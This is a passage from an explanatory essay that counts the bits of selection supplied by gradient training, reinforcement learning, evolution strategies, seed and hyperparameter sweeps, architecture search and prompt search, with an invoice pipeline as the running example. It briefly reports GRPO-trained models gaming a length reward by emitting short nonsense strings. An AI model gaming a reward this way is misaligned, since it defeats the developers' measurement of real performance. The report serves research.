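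*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) ties generalisation to the chance that a random network matches the function that produced the labels. Suppose this chance is 1 in 2ᵏ and every wrong network has an even chance of fitting each example. After k examples, about as many wrong networks as right ones will remain, and each further example will halve the number of wrong ones. If k is 20, identifying a right network would take only about 20 examples, but finding one would take about a million guesses. The search therefore makes Guess and Check hopeless, even though the amount of data needed may be modest.

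On this view, gradient training may find much the same networks that random selection would have found, with a tiny fraction of the computation. A hundred thousand random guesses provide about 17 bits of selection, while the same number of gradient steps can provide many millions, because each step starts from the last result and corrects all the weights together. In the lock example, the gradient is like a display that shows which way to turn each of the 100 dials.

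### What the data can supply and the weights can hold

The blind-copy argument limits how much selection gradient training can exert, as it does for outer search. In this case the copy has no training text, so at each step it trains on text it samples from the model's current predictions.

When the model gives the real next token a probability of one half, the copy picks that token half the time, and the loss on the token is one bit. At a probability of one quarter, the loss is two bits. The copy therefore has a 1 in 2ᴸ chance of reproducing the whole text, where L is the total loss in bits over the first pass through the data. This means the data can have contributed at most L bits to the result. Later passes don't raise this limit, because the copy already has the text by then.

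A language model's loss is usually around one bit per token, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with eight billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At that rate, its training data could have supplied around 15 trillion bits.

The weights can hold far less than that. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They then calculated how many bits each model saved when compressing the strings it had seen. As they enlarged the dataset, the saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in a stored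 weight carry no information about the data.

Other experiments give figures lower than 3.6 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used synthetic facts, such as invented biographical details, and got about 2, a result that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites alongside the 3.6. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data experiment with a different family of transformers (the standard design for language models) and finds about 0.8. The number of bits per weight evidently depends on the architecture and the training.

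The table applies these figures to a model of Pythia's size. Only the first row is a published estimate for Pythia; the others are the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight.

| Measure | Bits for 31 million weights |
|---|---|
| Chance of a random draw, from Scherlis and Belrose | 1.2 billion |
| Storage at 32 bits per weight | 0.99 billion |
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per weight, from Morris and colleagues | 112 million |
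| Capacity at 2 bits per weight | 62 million |
| Capacity at 0.8 bits per weight | 25 million |

The degrees of freedom in the invoice pipeline's searches allow 1,689 bits of selection, and the searches achieve 22 bits if they don't adapt. Even 25 million bits is about 15,000 times the first figure and a million times the second. The pipeline's language model is also about 250 times larger than Pythia 31M. These ratios are rough because they compare capacities with selection under different reference distributions, but no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

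A measure of useful structure should count only the general patterns a model has learned, but capacity also includes memorised details. A model full of memorised random strings would use all of its capacity. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text also memorise until they are full, and then start to replace memorised details with general patterns.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the information in a dataset into structure, which an observer with limited computing power can learn, and noise, which that observer can't predict. It calls the amount of structure "epiplexity" and defines it as the length of the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within a fixed compute budget, where the total includes the program itself.

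The loss curve gives an estimate of how much information a model absorbs in training. This method treats the loss that remains at the end as noise and measures the area between the curve and that final level. If a model trains on 100 billion tokens of English text and its loss averages 0.1 bits per token above the final value, the estimate is 10 billion bits. The estimate is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

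This shortcut isn't rigorous, and its figure is usually several times larger than the one from the stricter method Finzi and colleagues recommend. In that method, a student model trains on data that a teacher model generates, and they add up the KL divergence between the two models at each step. They used it to compare web text, chess games and small images. Structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information in all three. Text had the most structure, while over 99% of the information in the images was noise.

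The same work includes two warnings that apply to any argument based on counting bits. First, epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, not what the structure is for, so it can't distinguish a planner from a large collection of grammar rules. Second, computation can produce structure that the input doesn't obviously contain. AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing itself, started with only the rules of the game and a short learning algorithm, so by the usual definitions of information it learned almost nothing. A limit on the bits that enter a process therefore doesn't limit how complicated its product can be.

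### Reinforcement learning at one bit per episode

The gap between gradient training and outer search is much smaller in reinforcement learning, which developers typically use after a language model has learned from text. The model attempts a problem, a program marks the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Each attempt, called an episode, may run to thousands of tokens, but the only feedback is a single reward at the end.

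Thinking Machines found that reinforcement learning needs few trainable weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two much thinner matrices. The rank is the width of these thin matrices. At rank 1, the minimum, a model with eight billion weights gets about three million new ones. On school and competition mathematics, reinforcement learning at rank 1 reached the same accuracy as reinforcement learning on all eight billion weights. Later researchers have cut the number of trained weights to 13. In supervised training, where the model learns to predict given answers token by token, LoRA fell behind full training once it ran out of capacity.

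Their explanation starts from the form of the update in policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. After each episode, the algorithm takes a direction in weight space that would make the episode's text more likely and multiplies it by the advantage, which is how much better the reward was than the average for that problem. The algorithm can calculate the direction from the model and the text alone, so any new information in the update about what earns a reward must come from the advantage.

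Processing a message can't add information about its source (the data-processing inequality). The update therefore can't contain more information about the rewards than the advantage does, which is about one bit when answers are either right or wrong. This limit doesn't depend on model size, so it is the same for an update that changes eight billion weights as for a pass-or-fail score in an outer search.

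In one of Thinking Machines' runs on MATH, a set of competition problems, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, for a total of about 320,000 episodes and at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Its 5.3 million episodes could have supplied 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

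The invoice company's prompt search would use slightly more runs than the MATH training, but it can take in at most 8,647 bits because it adds up the results for each prompt before using them. Reinforcement learning can take in up to 320,000 bits because it can act on the result of every attempt.

Both figures are upper limits, and the actual amount depends on how uncertain the outcome was. A model that succeeds half the time gets a full bit from each attempt, one that succeeds 1% of the time gets 0.08 bits on average, and one that never succeeds gets nothing. The essay *bits per sample* notes that reinforcement learning needs more compute for each sample and, for most of training, also learns less from each one. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats reinforcement learning's success under these conditions as a puzzle.

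Gradient training can make a behaviour common with few bits of information about the reward. Part of the reason must be that the reward doesn't have to describe the behaviour. The model has already written an attempt, and the direction of the update already specifies how to make that attempt more likely, so the reward only determines the sign and size of the step. In Thinking Machines' longer runs, few bits were enough for backtracking and self-checking to become common, whether the training changed all the weights or only a small adapter.

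Thinking Machines caution that the limit of about one bit per episode may apply only to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also trained the model to predict what it will observe, or one that used written feedback, could learn much more. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes research agents that work on a task for 5 to 30 minutes and leave detailed logs of their errors, which training reduces to one number.

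### Searching the weights without gradients

Reinforcement learning gets so little information from each attempt that it is unclear how much it needs gradients. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* by adjusting all the weights of pretrained language models without calculating gradients. The models had between half a billion and eight billion weights.

In each round, the algorithm makes 30 copies of the model and adds a small random change to every weight of each copy. It scores the copies on the task and expresses each score relative to the average. Then it moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly, and the next round starts from the updated weights. After 500 rounds, it has scored 15,000 variants.

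The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For three of the seven models, the table shows the percentage of 2,000 test puzzles solved. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and the GRPO column gives results with 30 attempts per question.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
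| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion weights | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion weights | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

With the same number of evaluations, the evolution strategy gained an average of 36.4 percentage points across all seven models, and GRPO gained 21.4. One reason may be that reinforcement learning needs successes to reinforce, and the smallest model almost never solved a puzzle. Changing the weights directly can produce a copy that solves more puzzles, which the next round can build on. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* describes this as exploring in weight space rather than in action space, where one model samples many answers.

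The comparison may make the evolution strategy look better than it is, because Qiu and colleagues tuned each reinforcement-learning run over only four combinations of settings, and Countdown is a narrow task. In a second experiment, which rewarded shorter answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes earned reward by producing short strings of nonsense. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did this, even without a penalty for moving away from the original model. But that experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts, too few to show how the methods differ in general.

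It is still surprising that the method works. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies per round for networks with a few million weights. With 30 copies of a model that has eight billion weights, even perfect scores would give a step almost at right angles to the true gradient, with a cosine of about 0.00006, and the rest of the step would be random. Qiu and colleagues found that in most of the Countdown models the changes to the weights looked almost the same as a random walk, so most of that randomness must have done little harm. They suggest that only a few directions may matter when adapting a large model.

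The evolution strategy's scores also provide few bits. If each variant's score were the number of correct answers out of 200, the size of the training set, 15,000 scores could carry at most about 115,000 bits, far too few to choose billions of weights separately. That is only 13 times the ceiling for the invoice company's prompt search, which scores 1,000 variants. The evolution strategy's larger advantage is that it can make small changes to all the weights at once and add up their effects over 500 rounds, whereas changing a few words of a prompt may undo an earlier gain.

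An evolution strategy is a borderline case of outer search, because it averages the scores into an estimate of the gradient. RandOpt, which Gan and Isola (2026) propose in *Neural Thickets*, is a clear case. It scores random changes to the weights, keeps the best few copies and never takes a step (*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, 2026). The chosen copies then vote on each answer.

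Gan and Isola tried 5,000 random changes to a model of seven billion weights and got accuracy on Countdown that was competitive with both GRPO and an evolution strategy, even when those methods also used voting over several answers. Picking the best of 5,000 draws is about 12 bits of selection. The method is essentially Guess and Check starting from a pretrained model. Gan and Isola found that changes which improve a given task are common around large pretrained models, so a few thousand guesses are enough to find several. Such changes are so rare around small models that finding them takes gradient descent or another method that improves step by step.

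## How much do hyperparameter sweeps and model selection achieve?

When we calculate a search's bits from the number of variants it scores, we assume that the top-scoring variant is the best one. With a few hundred test cases, this is often false because each score depends partly on luck.

### How noise weakens a sweep

Suppose a configuration of the invoice pipeline would answer 80% of all possible invoice questions correctly. Its score on a random sample of 400 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. Suppose the true accuracies of the 200 configurations in the sweep have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the sampling errors are independent, the variances add, and the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 points. The best of 200 normal draws averages 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about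 6.1 points above the average configuration.

Most of that lead is luck. True differences between configurations account for one fifth of the variance in the scores, so on average only one fifth of a configuration's lead is real. For the winner, that is about 1.2 points. If the company could measure accuracy exactly, it would get the same gain by picking the best of five or six configurations. The sweep therefore achieves about 2.5 bits of selection on true accuracy, rather than 7.6.

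Adding questions would help far more than adding configurations. With 1,600 questions, the standard error falls to 1 point, half of the winner's lead is real, and the true gain rises to 1.9 points. The larger question set requires four times as many runs of the pipeline. To gain 1.9 points with only 400 questions, the company would have to try about 80,000 configurations, which requires 400 times as many runs.

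The example exaggerates the illusion in one respect, because all the configurations answer the same questions. A sample with many illegible scans lowers every score but barely changes the ranking. Luck can change the ranking only through questions that some configurations get right and others get wrong. If two configurations have 80% accuracy and unrelated errors, only one of them is right on about 128 of the 400 questions. If that number is only 32, the part of the noise that affects the ranking falls from 2 points to 1. The winner then looks 3.9 points better than average and is actually 1.9 points better, the same result as with 1,600 questions and unrelated errors.

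### Searching for a lucky seed

A random seed is an arbitrary number that fixes the random parts of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Developers have no reason to prefer one seed in advance, but they can try many and keep the best.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, did this with 10,000 seeds and a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting photographs into ten classes. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Computer-vision researchers would normally treat a 1.82-point difference as a significant advance. Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, using 50 seeds for each. The best and worst runs of each network differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points.

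A larger experiment suggests that luck explains nearly all of the difference between Picard's seeds, although Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a similar network 60,000 times and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

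Jordan estimated that the true accuracies of these runs had a standard deviation of 0.033 points, compared with about 0.15 points for the measured scores. Choosing the highest-scoring of the 60,000 seeds amounts to almost 16 bits of selection. Based on these figures, that seed would score about 0.64 points above average, but its true accuracy would be about 0.03 points above average, or three images in 10,000.

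The same data show that shared errors reduce noise. If the runs' errors were unrelated, an accuracy of 94.4% on 10,000 images would give a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The measured deviation is lower because nearly every run gets the easy images right and many runs fail on the same hard ones. Given the difficulty of each image, the remaining errors look independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one difficult image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If those errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

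Choosing a seed does help when training is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, 1,000 times each on a task of recognising paraphrases. The true standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model but 2.08 points for the larger one, so selecting among the larger model's runs could find one that was really better. True differences also grew when the test images differed in kind from the training images. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. An invoice company whose suppliers keep changing might therefore see real differences between runs, but it could pick out the better runs only if its validation questions included the new kinds of invoice.

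*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter. Jordan's results support that advice when training is unstable and count against it otherwise. A later paper, *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), examined whether networks had a provable guarantee against small changes to their input images. For handwritten digits, seeds that scored well on one test set also scored well on a second, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. On another dataset, Mars Frost, the correlation was as low as 31.1%. Developers can check whether a seed's advantage carries over in their own system by scoring the same runs on two separate sets of cases.

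### How many hyperparameters matter

Unlike seeds, hyperparameters often have large real effects, though usually only a few of them matter. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, tuned seven hyperparameters of small neural networks on eight image datasets. Their random searches of eight trials matched or beat earlier researchers' grid searches, which tried every combination of a few chosen values and averaged 100 trials per dataset.

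Grid search is less efficient than random search because it wastes trials on hyperparameters that make no difference. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a grid of nine trials tests just three values of it, three times each, while nine random trials test nine values. When Bergstra and Bengio modelled how accuracy depended on each hyperparameter, they found that only one to four of the seven mattered for any one dataset. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important ones varied between datasets.

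On the easiest dataset, searches of four or eight trials often did as well as much larger ones. Bergstra and Bengio inferred that roughly a quarter or an eighth of all configurations performed about as well as the best. Finding one of these configurations therefore took only two or three bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure.

Random search needed more trials when the dataset was harder or the range of options was wider. When the researchers added options for preprocessing the images, it needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently, because many of those options did harm. With 64 or more, it found better configurations than the narrower search had. For the invoice company, 200 random trials have an 87% chance of including at least one configuration from the best 1%, since the chance that they all miss is 0.99²⁰⁰.

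These experiments are old and used networks with a single hidden layer. In *Predictable Scale*, a much larger study of modern language models, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 models from scratch to find the best learning rate and batch size (the number of tokens the model processes in each training step). This took nearly a million GPU hours. A single search over all these runs would amount to 11.9 bits, but the runs covered many model sizes, amounts of data and designs. For a model with one billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, they compared 120 runs, or 6.9 bits.

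The loss formed a smooth bowl with a flat bottom, so a range of settings worked almost equally well. Using smaller models and datasets, Li and colleagues fitted formulas for the best learning rate η and batch size B:

η = 1.79 N^(−0.713) D^(0.307)

B = 0.58 D^(0.571)

N is the number of weights, excluding those that convert tokens to and from numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. For the billion-weight model, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. These settings produced a loss within 0.09% of the best among the 120 runs. Settings from earlier formulas produced losses 0.4% to 1% higher than the best.

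A full sweep at that size would therefore have improved the loss by less than a tenth of a percent over the formula. The formula still required a large outer search on smaller models, but that one search could serve many models. Its predictions also stayed within 0.25% of the best loss for three other mixtures of training data. However, the test stopped at a billion weights, which is small by current standards. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) extends this work with a law that treats model size, training steps and batch size as separate terms. The law correctly recovers how the best batch size scales, and can also predict the results of other batch sizes.

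Sweeps have so few degrees of freedom partly because each trial needs a complete run. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) describes a way to tune hyperparameters within a single run. The method estimates the gradient of the validation loss with respect to each hyperparameter by tracing its effect back through a few recent training steps, then adjusts the hyperparameter and continues training. A run took two to three times as long as normal, and could set a separate learning rate for every weight. Because the method relies on gradients, it isn't outer search, and it couldn't decide whether the invoice pipeline should have a checker.

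### Architectures and leaderboard entries

Architecture search looks more ambitious than a sweep because it changes the design of the network. Its elaborate methods include evolution, reinforcement learning and gradient-based approaches. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) compared two of the leading methods, ENAS and DARTS, with random search.

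One task was to design a small building block for a language model. The block has eight nodes, and each node takes its input from an earlier point in the block and applies one of four operations. That gives about 2.6 billion possible designs, so choosing one amounts to at most 31 bits of selection. Li and Talwalkar scored over 300 random designs, stopping the weak ones early to save computation. The best reached a perplexity of 56.4 (lower means better text prediction). The published results were 56.3 for ENAS, which uses reinforcement learning, and 55.7 for DARTS, which uses gradients to choose the design.

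The earlier random-search baseline had reached only 59.4, but it had tried just eight designs. On CIFAR-10, a baseline of 24 designs had an average error of 3.29%. Trying over 700 random designs lowered this to 3.03%, still behind DARTS at 2.76%. The elaborate methods had looked much stronger than they were because researchers had compared them with very small random searches.

Li and Talwalkar also tried a faster but noisier search. It trains one set of weights shared by all the designs and uses them to score 2,000 random designs, at about 0.2 minutes each instead of nine. The best design from four such trials reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than DARTS, but repeating the procedure with different seeds gave 56.5. This difference was larger than the gap between DARTS and the simpler random search. A human-designed language model did better than all of them, at 54.4.

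Companies also select among finished models. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let companies test several private variants without having to release or identify each one. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the vision leaderboard. Google tested 10 in the same period.

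If a company publishes only the best of 27 equally good variants, its published score will on average be two standard errors too high. A competitor that enters only one model gets no bonus of this kind. If the variants differ in quality, selection also brings a real improvement, as in the invoice sweep. Even this small amount of selection could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

The table converts the budgets into bits by taking log₂ of the number of variants. The two figures for Jordan's seeds are calculated from the published standard deviations.

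| Search | Variants compared | Bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters, Bergstra and Bengio | 8 | 3.0 | Matched or beat grids averaging 100 trials |
| Private leaderboard variants, Meta | 27 | 4.8 | Up to two standard errors of luck, if all were equally good |
| Learning rate and batch size, Li and colleagues | 120 | 6.9 | Loss less than 0.1% below that of the formula's settings |
| Language-model designs, Li and Talwalkar | over 300 | 8.2 | Perplexity 56.4, compared with 59.4 for the best of 8 |
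| Image-network designs, Li and Talwalkar | over 700 | 9.5 | Error 3.03%, compared with 3.29% for the best of 24 |
| Seeds, Picard | 10,000 | 13.3 | Measured accuracy 0.81 points above average |
| Seeds, Jordan | 60,000 | 15.9 | Measured accuracy about 0.64 points above average, true accuracy about 0.03 |

The searches with the most bits achieved some of the smallest gains, because seeds hardly affect true accuracy.

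### What happens when developers reuse a validation set

A winning score is too high on average because the developers use the same cases to choose the winner and to judge it. Russo and Zou proved that the average bias is at most

σ√(2I/n)

where n is the number of cases and σ measures how widely the result on a single case can vary (at most 0.5 when answers are either right or wrong). I is the information, in nats, that the choice of winner carries about the variants' scores.

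The formula has the same form as Mroueh's ceiling on the gain from selection, σ√(2·KL), but it limits how much luck can raise the chosen variant's score. Averaging over n cases reduces the spread in scores due to luck from σ to σ/√n. If the choice uses only I nats of information about the scores, luck can inflate the chosen variant's score by at most √(2I) times that reduced spread, on average.

When the invoice company picks one of 200 fixed configurations, I is at most ln 200, or 5.3 nats. The bias is then at most 8.1 points, and in the worked example it was 4.9. To guarantee an average bias below 2 points, the company would need about 6,600 questions. If it also used the same 400 questions to choose the prompt and the checkpoint from fixed lists, the bound would rise to 13.8 points.

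An adaptive search could do worse. In principle, the company's prompt search could use all 8,647 bits that its scores can carry, and the bound would then exceed 100 points and guarantee nothing. A real search would use far less of this information. But an adaptive search gets beyond log₂ N bits by using information about the validation cases, so a search that gains more from its scores has more opportunity to overfit to those cases.

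Machine-learning researchers have reused some test sets for years, so it is possible to check whether this reuse has led to overfitting. Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it, but they kept nearly the same order, and gains on the old test set came with gains at least as large on the new one. If reuse had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost some of their advantage, because researchers had developed them with the most knowledge of earlier scores. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images.

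Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a site where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on one part of the test data. A hidden part determines the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though contestants had a strong incentive to climb the visible ranking.

One explanation is that selection was weak compared with the amount of test data. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images. Choosing the best of 10,000 fixed models would use at most 9.2 nats of information from it, so Russo and Zou's bound limits the bias to about one percentage point. This is only a rough guide, because researchers also build on designs that scored well earlier, which can use more information than a single choice.

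Another explanation is that the models were similar. If two models make mostly the same mistakes, only a few images can change their order, so picking the better one overfits less than picking between two models with unrelated errors. Selecting from ten thousand similar models might overfit no more than selecting from a much smaller number of very different ones.

If weak selection protected ImageNet, a company with 400 questions and an automated search has much less protection. If similarity between the models did, small changes to a retriever may be safe to compare on the same questions, while prompts that make the language model behave quite differently carry more risk. Probably both contributed. The large differences in true accuracy between the published models must also have helped. If the true accuracy of the invoice configurations had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 1,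 the winner would look 14.8 points better than average and actually be 12.7 points better, even with the same 400 questions and unrelated errors.

### Why a few bits can still matter

Hyperparameter sweeps are still important. A learning rate that is too high can make the loss grow instead of fall, and one that is too low can leave the model barely trained by the end of training. Suppose that only a quarter of the learning rates between 0.001 and 10 allow a network to learn at all. Finding one that works takes only two bits of selection, but with any of the others the network would perform no better than chance.

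In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. Carefully tuned logistic regression, a simple statistical method, reached 91.56% accuracy, while a convolutional neural network, a much more complicated model, reached 91.58%. The researchers also write that automatic tuning was critical to the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016.

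The two bits that pick a workable learning rate determine whether gradient training can learn from the data at all. The first few bits in a sweep are usually the most valuable because they rule out settings that fail. Later bits mostly choose among settings that perform about equally well, where noise makes the differences hard to measure.

A sweep could also influence what kind of solution gradient training reaches. If half of the learning rates led a maze-solving model to memorise its route and the other half led it to learn a general planning procedure, one bit of selection would be enough to choose a model that plans. Gradient training would still have built the planning procedure, but without that selection the developers might have kept a model that had memorised the route.

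## How much do searches over prompts and pipeline code achieve?

The invoice company's sweep can select at most 24 bits, whereas it takes 1,661 bits to specify a prompt of 100 freely chosen tokens and ten times as many bits to specify a program of 1,000 tokens. Almost all of these strings are gibberish, but a language model usually writes the variants in a prompt or code search, and most of what it writes is at least sensible. The search therefore benefits from the model's training before any variant is scored, and a fair count has to separate that benefit from the improvement that comes from scoring.

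### How the proposer and the scores share the bits

Suppose an improvement to the invoice pipeline's prompt would turn up once in 2³⁰⁰ random strings of tokens, but a language model given the current prompt and a description of the job proposes it, or something equally good, once in 50 tries. Relative to random tokens, the improvement is worth 300 bits. Using scores to pick it out of about 50 proposals takes only log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, and the other 294.4 bits come from the language model.

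In general, let p be the share of random variants at least as good as the result, and let q be the same share among the proposer's variants. Then

−log₂ p = log₂(q/p) + (−log₂ q)

The first term on the right is the proposer's contribution and the second is selection's. Developers can estimate q by sampling many proposals without giving the model any feedback and counting how many do as well as the winner. They usually can't measure p, but they don't need it to judge the outer search.

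The bits from selection add up if the search builds on its winners. Twenty such improvements in a row would take about 1,000 evaluations, with 113 bits coming from the scores and 5,887 from the proposer. All these figures are invented for illustration. Selection keeps whatever raises the metric, while the proposer tends to write text that resembles good instructions in its training data, whether or not the metric rewards it.

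The proposer's share grows further if it can read what went wrong. Three pass-or-fail marks carry at most three bits. If the evaluator also names a document that the retriever missed, from a collection of a million, that can add 20 bits. Error messages and failed drafts may run to thousands of tokens and carry even more information, although much of it will be irrelevant. The proposer gets this feedback before it writes the next variant, so q rises and the search needs fewer tries.

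### Prompt search compared with reinforcement learning

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) builds a prompt search around this idea. It runs a pipeline on three training cases, shows a language model the full record of each run and written feedback, and asks it to rewrite the prompt of one component. If the new prompt does better than the old one on those three cases, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set. It then picks the next prompt to rewrite from those that score highest on at least one validation case.

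They compared GEPA with another prompt search, MIPROv2, and with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm in the Countdown experiments. MIPROv2 drafts 18 instructions and 18 sets of worked examples for each component, then uses earlier scores to decide which combinations to try. MIPROv2 had about the same evaluation budget as GEPA on each task, and GRPO had 24,000 runs of the pipeline. The table gives percentage scores on held-out test cases for pipelines that use Qwen3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights.

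| Task | GEPA's runs | Prompts GEPA proposed | Before | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 6,871 | 64 | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 3,593 | 17 | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 7,051 | 50 | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private data) | 2,426 | 38 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
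| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 1,839 | 90 | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 1,839 | 38 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |

The prompt search methods GEPA and MIPROv2 gained 9.6 and 2.6 points on average, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, gained 3.7. Agrawal and colleagues describe GEPA as using up to 35 times fewer runs than reinforcement learning, but this counts only the runs before GEPA found its best prompt (678 runs on IFBench). Over the whole search, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer runs than GRPO.

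With 300 test questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.9 points. GEPA's leads over GRPO on HotpotQA and HoVer are therefore clearly real, but its leads on IFBench and LiveBench-Math could be luck. GRPO's lead on AIME could also be luck, because that test had 30 problems, with five attempts at each.

The comparison may also understate what reinforcement learning can do. On HotpotQA, GRPO gained just one point from 24,000 runs. If each reward carried one bit, the training received at most 24,000 bits about the task, compared with up to 320,000 in the run on competition problems by Thinking Machines. Agrawal and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can use hundreds of thousands of runs. They trained a small adapter instead of all the weights, but a test on HoVer with full training showed a similar gap, so the adapter probably wasn't the problem. I think the results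 show that prompt search can learn much faster from a small number of runs, but not which method would do better with ten times as many.

GEPA needed only 17 to 90 proposals. Picking the best prompt from a fixed list of that length would be 4.1 to 6.5 bits of selection. On HotpotQA, most of the runs went to measuring prompts accurately enough to choose between them. Comparing 64 proposals with their parents on three cases each took about 380 runs, and the other 6,500 or so were enough to score about 20 prompts on all 300 validation questions.

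The prompts changed a great deal. One component of the HotpotQA pipeline writes a second search query after reading a summary of the first results. Its original prompt was one sentence, while the one GEPA found for GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, is several hundred words long. The new prompt includes the advice that if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the query should ask about the region. Specifying an exact 500-token prompt takes about 8,300 bits, but finding an equally good one takes far fewer because many prompts would work as well. Even so, the search made only 69 proposals, so almost all of the prompt's content must have come from the proposer and the records it read.

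A version of MIPROv2 that only chooses among drafted instructions, without worked examples, gives some idea of how much the reading helped. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it gained 4.1 points on average, while GEPA gained 12.2. It came within three points of GEPA on IFBench, HoVer and PUPA, so choosing from a short list of drafts worked nearly as well on those tasks. But on HotpotQA it stayed at the original pipeline's score of 38%, while GEPA reached 69%. HotpotQA alone accounts for almost two-thirds of the difference in average gain. The feedback on that task listed the relevant documents the pipeline had yet to find, which is much more useful than a score.

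Written feedback isn't enough by itself. Two other methods, TextGrad and Trace, received much the same feedback and a similar budget, but gained only 6.1 and 3.3 points. How a search uses its scores also matters. Agrawal and colleagues tested this on four of the tasks with Qwen3 8B, changing only GEPA's selection rule. The search gained 6.1 points when it always rewrote the prompt with the best overall score, and 5.1 when it kept the top four. GEPA's usual rule gained 12.4, because a prompt that is mediocre overall can contain a lesson that the leading prompt lacks. The better selection rule therefore doubled the improvement, even though the proposer supplied most of the bits.

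The prompts that GEPA found for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points without any changes, more than MIPROv2 achieved by searching on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. This suggests that the prompts mostly contain information about the tasks that any instruction-following model can use, and relatively little that exploits one model's quirks.

Another experiment did find a quirk, though. The researchers reversed the reward and searched for a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini do badly at AIME problems while keeping the task description intact. The prompt they found mixed the instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended most answers with the literal placeholder "<final answer>" instead of a number. Prompt scores can evidently have a much heavier tail than the scores of configurations in a typical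 sweep.

### Searching over code

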